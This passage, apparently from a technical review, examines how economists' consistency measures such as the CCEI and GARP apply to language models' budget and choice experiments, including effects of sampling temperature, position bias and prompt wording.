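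- The last buys equal quantities, q = 100/(p_A + p_B) of each good. A bundle with more than q of both goods would cost more than 100 points, so no affordable bundle has a smaller quantity above q. The program mimics a maximizer of min(x_A, x_B), the smaller of the two quantities.

In the social task, where A is money for the chooser and B is money for a stranger, these four programs would appear to have different moral outlooks. The second would appear to maximize the total payoff, the third to be completely selfish, and the fourth to be strictly egalitarian. All four score 1, though none of them uses any information about who gets the money.

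Some simple rules do fail, such as always buying the more expensive good. If the goods return 0.8 and 0.2 units per point in one round and the returns swap in another, a program following this rule spends 100 points on 20 units of one good, then 100 points on 20 units of the other. Each purchase would have cost only 25 points in the other round, so the program's CCEI is at most 0.25. A program that alternates between the goods regardless of price will usually contradict itself too. A high score therefore rules out responding to prices in the wrong direction and is strong evidence against switching arbitrarily from round to round.

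A program does not have to follow a rule exactly to score high. Suppose it ignores prices and draws the number of points to spend on A at random between 40 and 60. We can judge its choices by the utility function √(x_A·x_B), which ranks bundles in the same order as the product. An even split of the points maximizes this utility, and the program's worst draw achieves √(4 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 98 percent, of the maximum. Scaling a bundle up or down scales its utility by the same factor, so any bundle that costs less than about 98 percent of the budget gives less utility than the program's choice. The program's CCEI is therefore at least about 0.98 on any set of budgets.

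That is the average human score in the risk task. The random choosers in Bronars's test score far lower, about 0.72, because their choices vary from 0 to 100 points. The benchmark therefore rules out only one kind of randomness, and a chooser who wavers around the middle can score almost as well as a careful one.

### Which rules GPT-3.5's choices fit

The efficiency score cannot distinguish between these rules, but the price correlations and fitted preferences from the GPT experiment can help. In the fitted preferences, α is the weight on one good relative to the other, and ρ measures how readily the chooser substitutes between them. The table also includes a fifth rule, splitting the points in proportion to the returns, because the model's fitted preferences came close to it.

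| Chooser | Points on the better-paying good, returns 0.8 and 0.2 | Price correlation | α | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half on each | 50 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only the cheaper good | 100 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always good A | 100 if that is A, otherwise 0 | −1 | 1 | any |
| Equal quantities | 20 | undefined | any, strictly between 0 and 1 | toward −∞ |
| In proportion to returns | 80 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
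| GPT-3.5-Turbo, fitted | 78 to 83 | −0.951 to −0.992 | 0.501 to 0.512 | 0.466 to 0.520 |

The correlations for the second and third rules depend on how Chen and colleagues handled choices that include none of one good. The logarithm of relative quantity is undefined for those choices, so they adjusted them by 0.1 percent of the budget. If that means moving a tenth of a point to the missing good, that tenth of a point buys more of the good when its price is lower. Even the program that always buys A then gets a correlation of −1, although it never responds to prices.

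Of the four trivial programs, the price correlations rule out only buying equal quantities. That rule would keep the relative quantity constant, but GPT's relative quantities had a strong negative correlation with prices. The fitted parameters rule out the other three. An α near one half is incompatible with always buying A, and a ρ near one half rules out both an even split and buying only the cheaper good, because it lies midway between them. The estimates also varied little between runs, so the averages do not result from averaging runs that followed different trivial rules.

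The proportional rule, which does fit, is as short as the other four. In the risk task, it divides one return by the sum of both. A moderately risk-averse person who valued each outcome by the square root of the money would give exactly the same answer on every budget, so adding more budgets of the same kind would not help distinguish this person from a program that follows the rule.

### Consistency judged against chance

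When a test uses two goods and lets the chooser set the amounts freely, a score of 1 is a natural target because a consistent chooser can always reach it. Other designs make a perfect score unrealistic, so researchers compare the score with what random choices would produce. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) used this approach on 39 models tested in October 2024, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.

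The models rated five moral statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Each model faced 161 rounds. In the first it could give any ratings, and in each of the other 160 it had to choose one of 100 ready-made sets of five ratings. These options imposed a trade-off that works like a budget. For each of these rounds, Seror picked an extreme set of ratings as a starting point, such as full agreement with four statements and full disagreement with the fifth. Each step away from it used 2 units of the budget on one statement and 1 unit on the others, and every option used exactly 12 units. There are 32 extreme sets and five ways to choose the statement that uses 2 units, which gives 160 rounds.

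Unlike more money, more agreement is not always better, since a model might rate a statement 2 and consider both 1 and 3 worse. Seror therefore switched to the opposite starting point whenever the model's unrestricted answer was within budget, so that moving farther from the starting point would still bring the model closer to its preferred answer.

The short lists undermine a strict test of GARP. If the model chooses x in a round where y would have cost less than 12, under GARP this implies that the model prefers x to y. But y was not on the list, and perhaps nothing better than y was either, so even a perfectly consistent chooser can appear to contradict itself. A pass-or-fail test would also have been uninformative because every model would have failed, as the highest score was 0.417.

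Seror instead adapted a statistical test that economists had developed for consumer data. For each model, the test generates 1,000 random datasets by picking options at random from the same lists that the model saw. The model passes at the 5 percent level if no more than 50 of them score at least as high as it did. Because the random choices come from the same lists, the comparison accounts for contradictions that the lists make unavoidable. Some models chose "Option 1" every time, but the options were in random order, so this amounted to picking at random and did not help them pass.

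Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5 percent level, and two of those also passed at the 1 percent level. If all 39 had picked at random, about two would pass at the 5 percent level on average, and the chance of seven or more passing would be about 0.3 percent if the results were independent. They are not quite independent, because many of the models are versions of one another. The surplus suggests that some models were choosing according to a pattern, but it does not show which ones, and one or two of the seven could have passed by luck.

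At the other end of the ranking, there were five models for which at least 95 percent of the random datasets scored as high or higher. Again, about two would be expected by chance. Those models may have followed some pattern that scores as inconsistent on this test, or the random datasets may poorly represent how models choose when they have no stable preferences.

Seror calls the passing models' answers "nearly consistent", meaning unusually consistent for choices from these lists. Their CCEIs were between 0.333 and 0.417, well below 1. At 0.4, the analyst has to shrink every budget by 60 percent before the contradictions disappear. The models in the middle of the ranking, which did about as well as their random counterparts, scored roughly 0.32. Seror warns that the raw scores probably understate the models' consistency, since the lists may have left out the answers the models would have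 preferred.

Scores from different designs are therefore not comparable. In the moral survey, a CCEI of 0.4 is higher than almost all random choosers score, while in the GPT budget tasks random choosers average 0.72. Even within the survey, Llama 3.2 1B passed with a score of 0.333, while GPT-4o failed with the same score because 30 percent of the random datasets built from its lists scored at least as high.

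A simple rule could explain these results too. A program that always picked the option closest to the middle of all five scales would follow one stable ranking and should do better than random choosers. For the seven passing models, Seror estimated ideal ratings between 2.2 and 3.06 on the 0-to-5 scale, close to what such a program would produce.

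## What a score below one measures

Scores often differ by a few hundredths between language models, or between models and people. In the risk task of Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.018 higher than people. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.047 higher than Llama-3.1-8B on the same kind of task.

The difference in behavior behind such a gap depends on the prices. Suppose that two goods return 0.8 and 0.6 per point, that the returns swap in a second round, and that a chooser puts the same number of points on the higher-return good both times. At 43 points or more, the choices are consistent and the CCEI is 1. Below that, the score falls by about 0.006 per point, so 41 points give a score of 0.99 and 34 points give 0.95. With returns of 0.8 and 0.2, the score stays at 1 down to 20 points, then falls by almost 0.04 per point, so the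 gap between 0.99 and 0.95 reflects a difference of one point instead of seven.

Equal changes in behavior can change the score by different amounts. With returns of 0.8 and 0.6, a chooser who moves 25 points, from 70 to 45, keeps a score of 1, but the score falls to 0.87 for one who moves from 45 to 20.

### The dispute over wasted income

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, still interpret the shortfall from 1 as the most a decision maker loses through inconsistent choices, so a CCEI of 0.95 means a loss of up to 5 percent of the budget.

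Echenique objects that calling money wasted requires knowing what the chooser could have gained by spending it differently, which in turn requires a measure of the chooser's welfare. When choices satisfy GARP, there is at least a range of utility functions that could serve as this measure, but no utility function fits choices that violate GARP, so it is unclear by what standard the money was wasted.

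In the two-choice example with a CCEI of 0.8, the chooser bought x₁ when x₂ cost half as much, and later bought x₂ when x₁ cost 80 percent as much. If the chooser likes x₂ at least as well as x₁, the first purchase wasted at least 50 percent of the budget. If the chooser likes x₁ at least as well as x₂, the second purchase wasted at least 20 percent. The shortfall of 0.2 is the loss under the second ranking, which implies less waste, and nothing in the data shows that this ranking is the right one.

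Polisson and Quah reply that the index has an exact meaning even if nobody knows the chooser's true preferences. They ask how cheaply the chooser could have reached the utility of each chosen bundle. Apart from an arbitrarily small margin, a CCEI of 0.95 then means two things:

- Under at least one continuous, increasing utility function, any bundle as good as the chosen one would have cost at least 95 percent as much, in every round.
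- Under every such function, there is at least one round in which the chooser could have matched the chosen bundle for about 95 percent of its cost or less.

The usual phrase "up to 5 percent" is therefore accurate only under the most favorable utility function. Under every utility function, the chooser overpaid by about 5 percent or more in some round. The figure also describes the worst round, not the whole budget. In the two-choice example, the more favorable ranking allows the first purchase to be fully efficient, so the loss could be as little as 10 percent of total spending.

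This reasoning fits shoppers best, since they can spend what they save on other things. A laboratory subject cannot keep unspent points, so Polisson and Quah imagine the experimenter taking away part of the budget. If a subject's choices are fully consistent, there is a utility function under which any cut in any round would leave the subject worse off. If the CCEI is 0.9, under every utility function there is a round in which the subject could have reached the same utility with a budget nearly 10 percent smaller. The same description applies to a language model's answers, although the points are imaginary.

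A chooser with a score of 1 may still have been able to save money overall. Polisson and Quah give the example of a consumer who buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). The two purchases cost 10 in total, and buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost 8, yet the data satisfy GARP. They defend this result by arguing that the consumer may want more food during a festival even if prices are higher then.

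Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, study a measure that does count such savings. It is the most the consumer could have saved by making the same purchases in a different order, here 2 out of 10. They prove that this amount equals the consumer's overpayment for the total utility obtained, minimized over all well-behaved utility functions. The measure is easy to interpret as an amount of money, but it sets a stricter standard than GARP, as the festival example shows.

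Polisson and Quah answer the charge that a score of 0.95 has no clear meaning, as long as the score isn't described as 5 percent of income wasted. They see no difficulty in interpreting the index. Echenique also complains that the index is a poor way to rank choosers, which could be true even if its meaning is exact. Andrews accepts that the limitations Echenique describes are inherent to the measure.

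### Unstable preferences with the same score

Echenique compares two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice acts on a second set of preferences in one period out of ten, and Bob does so in every other period. Bob's preferences are much less stable, but both consumers have a CCEI of 0.8.

The two-choice example can reproduce this result over ten periods. Suppose the usual preferences lead to buying x₁ at the first prices, and the second set of preferences leads to buying x₂ at the second prices. Alice then buys x₁ nine times and x₂ once, while Bob buys each five times. One purchase of each is enough to create the contradiction, and repeating them does not change the point at which it disappears.

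Other indices distinguish Alice from Bob. The Houtman-Maks index, the largest share of choices that are consistent with one another, is 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) also describes an index by Hal Varian that shrinks each period's budget by its own fraction instead of shrinking them all equally. Removing Alice's contradictions requires a 20 percent cut in one period, while removing Bob's requires the same cut in five.

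| | CCEI | Houtman-Maks index | Average cut per period (Varian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2% |
| Bob | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10% |

A language model might switch between two response patterns, for example by dividing its points in proportion to the returns in some rounds and evenly in others. Its CCEI would then depend on how severely the choices from the two patterns contradict each other on the budgets tested. How often the model switches would matter only because frequent switching makes the worst contradiction more likely to appear.

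Echenique also shows that the ranking can reverse, so that the chooser with less stable preferences gets the higher score. Two imaginary models can do this on budgets like those in the GPT experiment. One alternates between the proportional rule and the even split from round to round. Its CCEI is at least 0.91 on any budgets with returns between 0.1 and 1, because a single utility function gives both rules at least 91 percent of the highest utility available. (The function belongs to the family that Chen and colleagues fitted, with α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3.)

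The other model follows the proportional rule in all 25 rounds but once gives its two numbers in the wrong order. In that round the returns are 0.9 and 0.1, and it puts 10 points instead of 90 on the good with the higher return, which buys (9, 9). In another round the returns are 0.6 and 0.15, and it correctly answers 80 and 20, which buys (48, 3). The bundle (9, 9) would have cost 75 points in the round with the correct answer, and (48, 3) would have cost about 83 points in the round with the slip. The model's CCEI is therefore at most 0.83, so one transposed answer lowers the score more than changing the rule in every round does.

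A psychological interpretation of the index has the same problem. *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency* (Dziewulski, 2020) shows that the CCEI is equivalent to a measure of how different two options must be before the chooser can tell them apart. This is a natural way to describe someone who is slightly imprecise in every round, but it would be misleading for the model that transposed one answer, because its other 24 answers were exact.

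The CCEI depends only on the last cycle to break, so a dataset may contain one contradiction of that severity or a hundred, along with any number of milder ones, and still get the same score. *Extent of Irrationality of the Consumer* (Opatrný, 2017) found that removing each subject's worst observation raised the consistency of a dataset by 6 percentage points.

Longer datasets also give a chooser more chances to make a bad mistake. If a model slips independently in 1 percent of rounds, 22 percent of its 25-round datasets will contain at least one slip, but 63 percent of its 100-round datasets will. Its average score would tend to fall as researchers added rounds, even though the model had not changed.

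### When a perfect score conceals a violation

Chen, Lanier and Quah give an example in which choices violate GARP but still score 1 because of an exact tie. A consumer buys (4, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (2, 5) at prices (1, 2), spending 12 each time. At the first prices (2, 5) would have cost 9, so the consumer ranks (4, 4) strictly above it. At the second prices (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12, so the consumer ranks (2, 5) at least as high, which violates GARP. But if the budgets shrink by any amount, (4, 4) is no longer affordable at the second prices and the contradiction disappears, so the CCEI is 1.

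Replacing the CCEI with another index does not solve the problem. If the consumer had bought (3.99, 4.02) instead of (4, 4), the first purchase would still have cost 12, but that bundle would have cost 12.03 at the second prices and the data would have satisfied GARP. Datasets that satisfy GARP can be arbitrarily close to this one, which violates it, so an index that varies continuously with the choices must give this dataset a perfect score. Chen, Lanier and Quah prove that no index can both vary continuously and detect every violation. The CCEI is continuous and misses the violation in this example, while the Houtman-Maks index detects it but jumps from 1 to one half.

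Violations with a CCEI of 1 can be common in experiments on people. Murphy and Banerjee (2015), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, reviewed four studies and found that these made up most violations in three.

Andrews's lemma that exact ties have probability zero assumes random prices, full spending and choices that each depend only on their own round. It also assumes that income is the same in every round or varies independently of prices. A tie occurs when the bundle chosen in one round would have cost exactly the budget of another round. The choice did not depend on the other round's prices, so we can hold the bundle fixed and treat those prices as drawn afterward. With two goods, the price pairs that produce a tie lie on a straight line, and a draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing on a given line. Twenty-five rounds contain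 only 600 such comparisons, so the probability of any tie is still zero. Without ties, every comparison in a cycle is strict. The cycle therefore remains after a small enough reduction in the budgets, so any violation brings the score below 1.

Keeping earlier answers in the conversation breaks the condition that each choice depend only on its own round. In the baseline of *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, the conversation included earlier prices, so the model could use them when choosing a later bundle. It could, for instance, choose the bundle where the new budget line crosses an old one, which costs exactly 100 points at both rounds' prices. The proof still rules out ties in the other direction, where an earlier bundle costs exactly 100 points at later prices, because the model chose that bundle before seeing those prices. If one prompt contains all 25 price pairs,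 the model sees every price before it answers, so ties become possible in both directions.

The GPT experiment also did not meet the condition that prices come from a continuous distribution, because Chen and colleagues rounded the returns to two decimals. A set of 25 rounds drawn by their rule can be expected to contain three or four pairs with the same return on the first good. Suppose the returns are 0.8 and 0.2 in one round and 0.8 and 0.5 in another. In the first round, a model puts 80 points on the first good and 20 on the second, which buys (64, 4). In the second round, it puts all 100 points on the first good, which buys (80, 0). The bundle (80, 0) would have cost exactly 100 points in the first round, and (64, 4) would have cost only 88 in the second. The choices violate GARP, but the CCEI is 1. A tie through a shared return requires the model to put everything on one good, so it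 should be rare for a model that divides its points roughly in proportion to the returns.

Researchers who only want to report results can run the GARP check alongside the score. The lemma matters more for Andrews's proposal to penalize the shortfall from 1 during training, because choices that violate GARP but have a CCEI of 1 would receive no penalty.

### Reporting scores near the ceiling

When most datasets score 1, the average doesn't show how far the others fall below 1. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the same average score in the time task as in the social task, although fewer of its datasets violated GARP in the time task. Those that did must have averaged about 0.97, compared with 0.98 in the social task, which means their violations were more serious on average.

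The problem is worse for stronger models. GPT-4o averaged 0.994 in the social task of the 2025 study, a total shortfall of 0.6 over 100 runs, which could come from one run at 0.4 or sixty runs at 0.99, with the rest at 1. In the risk task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged 1.000, so a better model could not score higher. A change to the prompt may alter the choices and still leave the average at 1.000, because many different rules earn a perfect score.

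Plotting the full distribution of scores avoids much of this problem. Dembo and colleagues show, for every possible score, the share of their 154 human subjects who scored at least that high. Only 20 subjects, or 13 percent, scored exactly 1. The subjects divided their money among three assets, so this figure can't be compared directly with pass rates from two-good tasks.

Dembo and colleagues also calculate scores for stricter standards, such as maximizing expected utility with equal probabilities for the three states. None of their subjects met that standard exactly, and 28.6 percent scored above 0.9 on it. A stricter score could help distinguish language models that all score 1 on the ordinary CCEI. In a risk task with two equally likely assets, a program that always buys asset A has an ordinary CCEI of 1. But if A returns 0.2 dollars per point and B returns 0.8, the program spends 100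 points on a 50 percent chance of 20 dollars. It could have bought the same chance through B for 25 points, so a score that treats the two assets symmetrically would be at most 0.25. The proportional rule, which an expected-utility maximizer could also follow, would still score 1.

Echenique advises reporting several indices. Chen and colleagues did so in 2023, giving the full distribution of scores, the number of datasets without violations, and results for the Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices. The model outperformed people on all of them. The Houtman-Maks index is especially useful alongside the CCEI because it depends on how many choices conflict, not how severely. A CCEI of 0.83 with 24 of 25 choices consistent points to one serious error, while a CCEI of 0.95 with only 15 consistent choices points to frequent, mild contradictions.

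## Sampling temperature and random variation in answers

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so one model can answer the same budget question differently each time. In the budget experiments, more randomness has not produced more contradictions or lower efficiency scores.

### What the temperature setting changes

Before each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word, part of a word or symbol) a score for how well it would continue the text. Temperature controls how the software turns these scores into probabilities. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of picking token i is

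pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

This formula is called the softmax. Only differences between scores matter, and dividing by a smaller T enlarges them.

Suppose a model is about to state how many points it puts on the first good, and each possible number is a single token. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 60 percent for 80, 30 percent for 70 and 10 percent for 75. Halving the temperature squares the ratio of any two tokens' probabilities.

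| Temperature | 80 points | 70 points | 75 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0, the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software picks the token with the highest score. At very high temperatures, all tokens become almost equally likely.

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token scores unscaled, as they are during training. For that reason, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* recommends 1 for models whose providers give no default. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 restores the model's own randomness without adding more. If a model gives one number a probability of 99.9 percent at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature changes almost nothing. Neither budget experiment used a temperature above 1, which makes answers more random than the trained probabilities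 imply.

### Stable scores between 0 and 1

Chen and colleagues ran their baseline at a temperature of 0 and repeated it at 0.5 and 1. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average CCEI stayed about the same in all four domains. Neither the average estimated preference parameters nor the correlations between prices and quantities changed significantly.

At higher temperatures, the standard deviation of ρ, the parameter for how readily the model substitutes one good for the other, rose in every domain, so the runs became less alike. The share of invalid responses also rose, to 4.7 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and 9.8 percent at 1. Chen and colleagues left these responses out of the analysis.

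*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. No model's scores changed significantly in either the risk or the social task. The researchers had calculated that 24 runs per condition would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01, and they used 100. However, they based that calculation on the spread of GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores, which clustered close to 1. Llama's average was lower and its scores were probably more spread out, so the tests could have missed a small effect on Llama. In the risk task, GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's average scores were at the ceiling, which could hide changes in their choices.

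The result makes it easier to compare studies, because researchers use different temperatures. Of the 12 published experiments on language models that the paper reviews, three used a temperature of 0 and five used 1.

### The effect of dropping answers

Leaving out invalid answers can hide an effect of temperature in two ways. The excluded answers may come from the runs in which the model behaved most erratically. Removing choices also makes the test easier to pass. With 9.8 percent of its answers missing, a run of 25 choices shrinks to 22 or 23, and the number of pairs that could conflict falls from 300 to about 240.

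The effect of the missing tenth depends on whether GPT-3.5-Turbo failed in whole runs or one answer at a time. If it failed in whole runs, and each lost run would have scored 0.72, like a random chooser, including them would lower an average of 0.998 to about 0.97, a little below the human average of 0.980 for risk. This assumption is pessimistic, but it means that including the missing tenth could lower the average by more than the original gap between the model and people.

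Chen and colleagues warned the model in the prompt that a missing answer would count as a random choice. If they had applied that rule at a temperature of 1, and each answer had failed independently, 92 percent of the runs would have contained at least one random choice.

Dropped answers cannot fully explain the high scores, though. GPT-4o's baseline runs in the 2025 experiment used its default temperature of 1, the highest setting tested. Those runs contained no invalid answers, and their scores were still close to 1.

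### Why random errors may not lower the score

The budgets themselves absorb a lot of noise. Take a budget of 100 points and two rounds, with prices of (2, 1) in the first and (1, 2) in the second. A chooser who spends a share s of the first budget on good A buys 50s units of A and 100(1 − s) units of B. In the second round this bundle would have cost 200 − 150s points, which is within the budget only if s is at least 2/3. By the same reasoning, the second bundle was affordable in the first round only if the chooser spent at most 1/3 of the second budget on A. A contradiction requires both. (If both shares are exactly at these limits, the two bundles are identical and there is no contradiction.)

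A chooser who aims for an even split must therefore miss by about 17 percentage points toward the more expensive good in both rounds. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about a third of the answers are off by more than 10 points. The chance of missing by at least 17 points toward the more expensive good is then about 5 percent in one round and 0.2 percent in both.

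A chooser that divides the points in proportion to the returns, as GPT-3.5-Turbo nearly did, is even safer. It aims to put 33 points on A in the first round and 67 in the second, so it would have to miss by 33 points both times to choose inconsistently. With the same noise, that happens about once in five million attempts.

As with random choosers, nearly equal prices make contradictions more common but milder. At prices of (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1), the limits move to 52.4 and 47.6 percent, and the noisy even splitter contradicts itself about one time in six. If it misses an even split by 10 percentage points toward the more expensive good both times, its CCEI is 0.985. If it spends everything on the more expensive good both times, its CCEI is 0.91.

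A slightly noisy chooser may often fail GARP over 25 rounds and still have a high CCEI, like the earlier program that put a random 40 to 60 points on one good. By the same argument, a model that always stays within 5 points of the proportional split has a CCEI of at least about 0.989 on any budgets with returns between 0.1 and 1.

Temperature may also create differences between runs that a score for each run does not measure. The wider spread of ρ shows that GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers did vary. Some of that spread may come from estimating ρ on noisier answers. But a random early answer could also set the pattern for the rest of its run, making answers consistent within each run but not across runs. Chen and colleagues could have detected this with their check that mixed answers from different runs, but they applied it only to the baseline at a temperature of 0.

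A score that stays the same as temperature rises from 0 to 1 is therefore weak evidence that a model's answers are stable. It shows that any randomness in the answers did not produce severe contradictions within a run.

### Choice as a random draw

An efficiency score is computed from one answer to each question and treats any variation as error. Economists also use random utility models, which treat variation as part of the behavior. Each time the chooser faces a menu, it draws a ranking of the options from a fixed distribution and takes the highest-ranked option available. The data are choice probabilities, and the test is whether a single distribution over rankings could have produced them all. Under this model, adding an option to a menu can never make an existing option more likely to be chosen.

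Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that a model answering with a single token fits this description exactly within any one prompt. Take each token's score, add T times a random shock, and pick the token with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, token i wins with probability

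1 / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ − zᵢ)/T),

which is the softmax formula rearranged. To derive this, fix the shock to token i, multiply the chances that each other token stays below it, and average over all values of that shock.

Economists call this the logit model, and they usually have to estimate its utilities from people's choices. With an open-weight language model, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect, they can read the scores directly.

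The equivalence is not evidence of coherence, because even arbitrary scores produce a logit choice model. Within one prompt, the scores always rank the options consistently. An AI system's preferences are stable only if one option's advantage over another stays the same when the prompt changes.

*What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed* (Helzner, 2026), a pilot study, uses the logit form to measure how closely GPT-4o's choices follow expected utility. GPT-4o wrote an assessment of each of several insurance claims and then chose one to send for investigation. In the logit form, the probability of choosing a claim is proportional to exp(α × expected utility), so a higher α means that GPT-4o more often chooses the claim with the highest expected utility. Helzner estimated α from 300 choices at each of five temperatures.

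GPT-4o's α fell by about 31 per unit of temperature (90 percent interval: 8 to 66), and the probability of an overall downward trend was about 99 percent. The decline was less clear from one setting to the next, as the estimates at 0.3 and 0.7 were almost the same. The highest temperature tested was 1.5, above the range used in the budget experiments.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no clear trend on the same task. Its median estimates of α were 74, 55, 77, 74 and 57 at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. If temperature affected only the token that names the chosen claim, α would be proportional to 1/T and would fall to a fifth of its value between 0.2 and 1, but Claude's estimate went from 55 to 57. The narrower temperature range made an effect harder to detect, and the probability that GPT-4o's slope was steeper than Claude's was only about 82 percent.

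Helzner points out that the same temperature setting may produce different amounts of randomness at different providers. Temperature also affected both the written assessments and the final choice. The problems all came from one pool of 30 claims, so the comparisons between temperatures are somewhat less certain than the intervals indicate. The GPT-4o result is some evidence that temperature can matter, but it does not establish a general rule.

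### Stable rankings and unstable weights

Buchanan and Foster tested whether scores stay stable across prompts. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The models replied with one letter, sampled at a temperature of 1 and without extended reasoning. The researchers read each letter's score directly from the seven open-weight models and, in most tests of the other five, estimated each letter's probability from repeated answers.

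Every model favored a portfolio with a higher return and less risk over one that was worse on both counts. Their preferences were also nearly transitive. When they favored option A over B and B over C in separate prompts, 11 of the 12 models also favored A over C at least 95 percent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 86 percent of the time.

The models did much worse when two options were identical. An index of 1 means a model gives both labels the same probability, and 0 means it always picks the same label. Another index measures whether the odds of choosing one portfolio over another stay the same when the menu also includes a third that is worse than both.

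| Model | Transitivity | Identical portfolios treated equally | Odds stable after adding a worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |

To calculate the transitivity figures, Buchanan and Foster showed the models each pair of options in both orders, averaged out the advantage of position, and recorded which option was more likely to be chosen. Someone who asks a model once gets one random answer to one ordering, so single answers could form cycles more often than the table indicates.

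Lowering the temperature makes a model treat identical options more unequally. For Llama 3.1 8B, Buchanan and Foster estimate that the first label has a score advantage of 0.17. When two portfolios are equally good, the model therefore has a 54 percent chance of picking the first label at a temperature of 1 and a 58 percent chance at 0.5. At 0 it picks the first label every time, so its answers repeat perfectly even though the order of the options decides them.

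Picking one of two identical portfolios costs nothing, and Buchanan and Foster conclude that this violation has no economic consequence. But their appendix shows that position also decided some choices between different portfolios. Among the open-weight models, it decided 14 percent of the choices that traded a higher return against more risk, and 42 percent when the portfolios were about equally good. It never decided the choice when one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk.

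Asking for an explanation first made the estimated position effect larger in all four models tested this way, and reversed its direction in one of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the odds in favor of the first label between equally good portfolios rose from 1.2:1 to about 14:1. Buchanan and Foster improved the same model's index for identical portfolios from 0.84 to about 0.99 by training it toward a chosen attitude to risk, with penalties for depending on position.

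The low figures in the last column of the table can correspond to changes that few users would notice. Gemma's index of 0.122 corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds, which is the same size as a drop in probability from 99.9 to 98.5 percent. The models' rankings of portfolios were much more stable than the strength of their preferences.

### A random utility test of two recent models

The logit model is a strict standard because it requires the odds between two options to stay fixed whatever else is on the menu. Random utility models in general allow a new option to take a larger share of one rival's choices than of another's. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) applied this more permissive test to GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

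Each model chose from menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches. The researchers used every menu of two or three watches and 3 percent of the menus of each larger size, 8,807 in all. They asked each model about each menu 2,000 times, shuffling the watches every time, for about 17.6 million choices per model. There are about 6.4 quadrillion ways to rank 18 watches. Existing methods could not complete the test within 24 hours, while the new algorithm, the paper's main subject, took about two minutes.

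Both models failed, with p-values of 0.000. The distance from the nearest random utility model was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna (95 percent confidence interval 11.9 to 14.8) and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash (5.5 to 9.0). DeepSeek's choices were closer to random utility, and Chang and colleagues report that the difference is significant at the 10 percent level.

Randomness alone cannot explain these failures. A program that picks watches uniformly at random passes the test, since it behaves as if every ranking were equally likely. A program that always takes the first watch listed would also pass, because shuffling the list makes its choices uniform. A model fails only if its choices depend on the menu in a way that no fixed mixture of rankings can reproduce, for instance if it chooses one watch more often when adding a third makes the first look like a better deal. The distance does not show which menus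 cause the failure.

The departures may still be modest in size. The method minimizes the sum of squared differences between the observed choice frequencies and those of a random utility model. If the reported distances are plain sums of these squared differences, the average per menu is about 0.0015 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.0008 for DeepSeek. On a menu of two watches, the observed frequencies would then differ from the random utility model's by about 3 percentage points for GPT-6 Luna and 2 for DeepSeek. Sampling error would add at most 4.4 to the total on average, so both distances are larger than sampling error alone would explain.

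Chang and colleagues also extend their method to budget choices, although they tested the two models only on watches. The earlier example with prices of (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows how this test differs from GARP. No single utility function leads to spending more than 2/3 on A in the first round and less than 1/3 on A in the second. To fit a random utility model, the probabilities of these two choices only have to add up to no more than 1. Someone who picks every split with equal probability makes each of these choices 1/3 of the time, so the total is 2/3 and they pass. But one in nine of their pairs of answers violates GARP. A language model could also pass a random utility test on budgets and still give answers that violate GARP within a single run.

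## Prompt wording, answer format and assigned roles

Raising the temperature barely changed GPT-3.5-Turbo's average efficiency scores, but rewording the budgets lowered them sharply. When Chen and colleagues presented the same kind of budgets in two other ways, the model's average score fell in all four domains, in one case to slightly below that of random choosers.

### Inverted prices and listed options

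The baseline prompt stated what one point returns, for example 0.8 dollars from Asset A and 0.2 dollars from Asset B. The inverted version stated how many points it takes to get one dollar, which is 1.25 for A and 5 for B. Experimenters have used both wordings with people. Rounding to two decimals changes a price by at most half a percent, so the budgets are practically identical under the two wordings.

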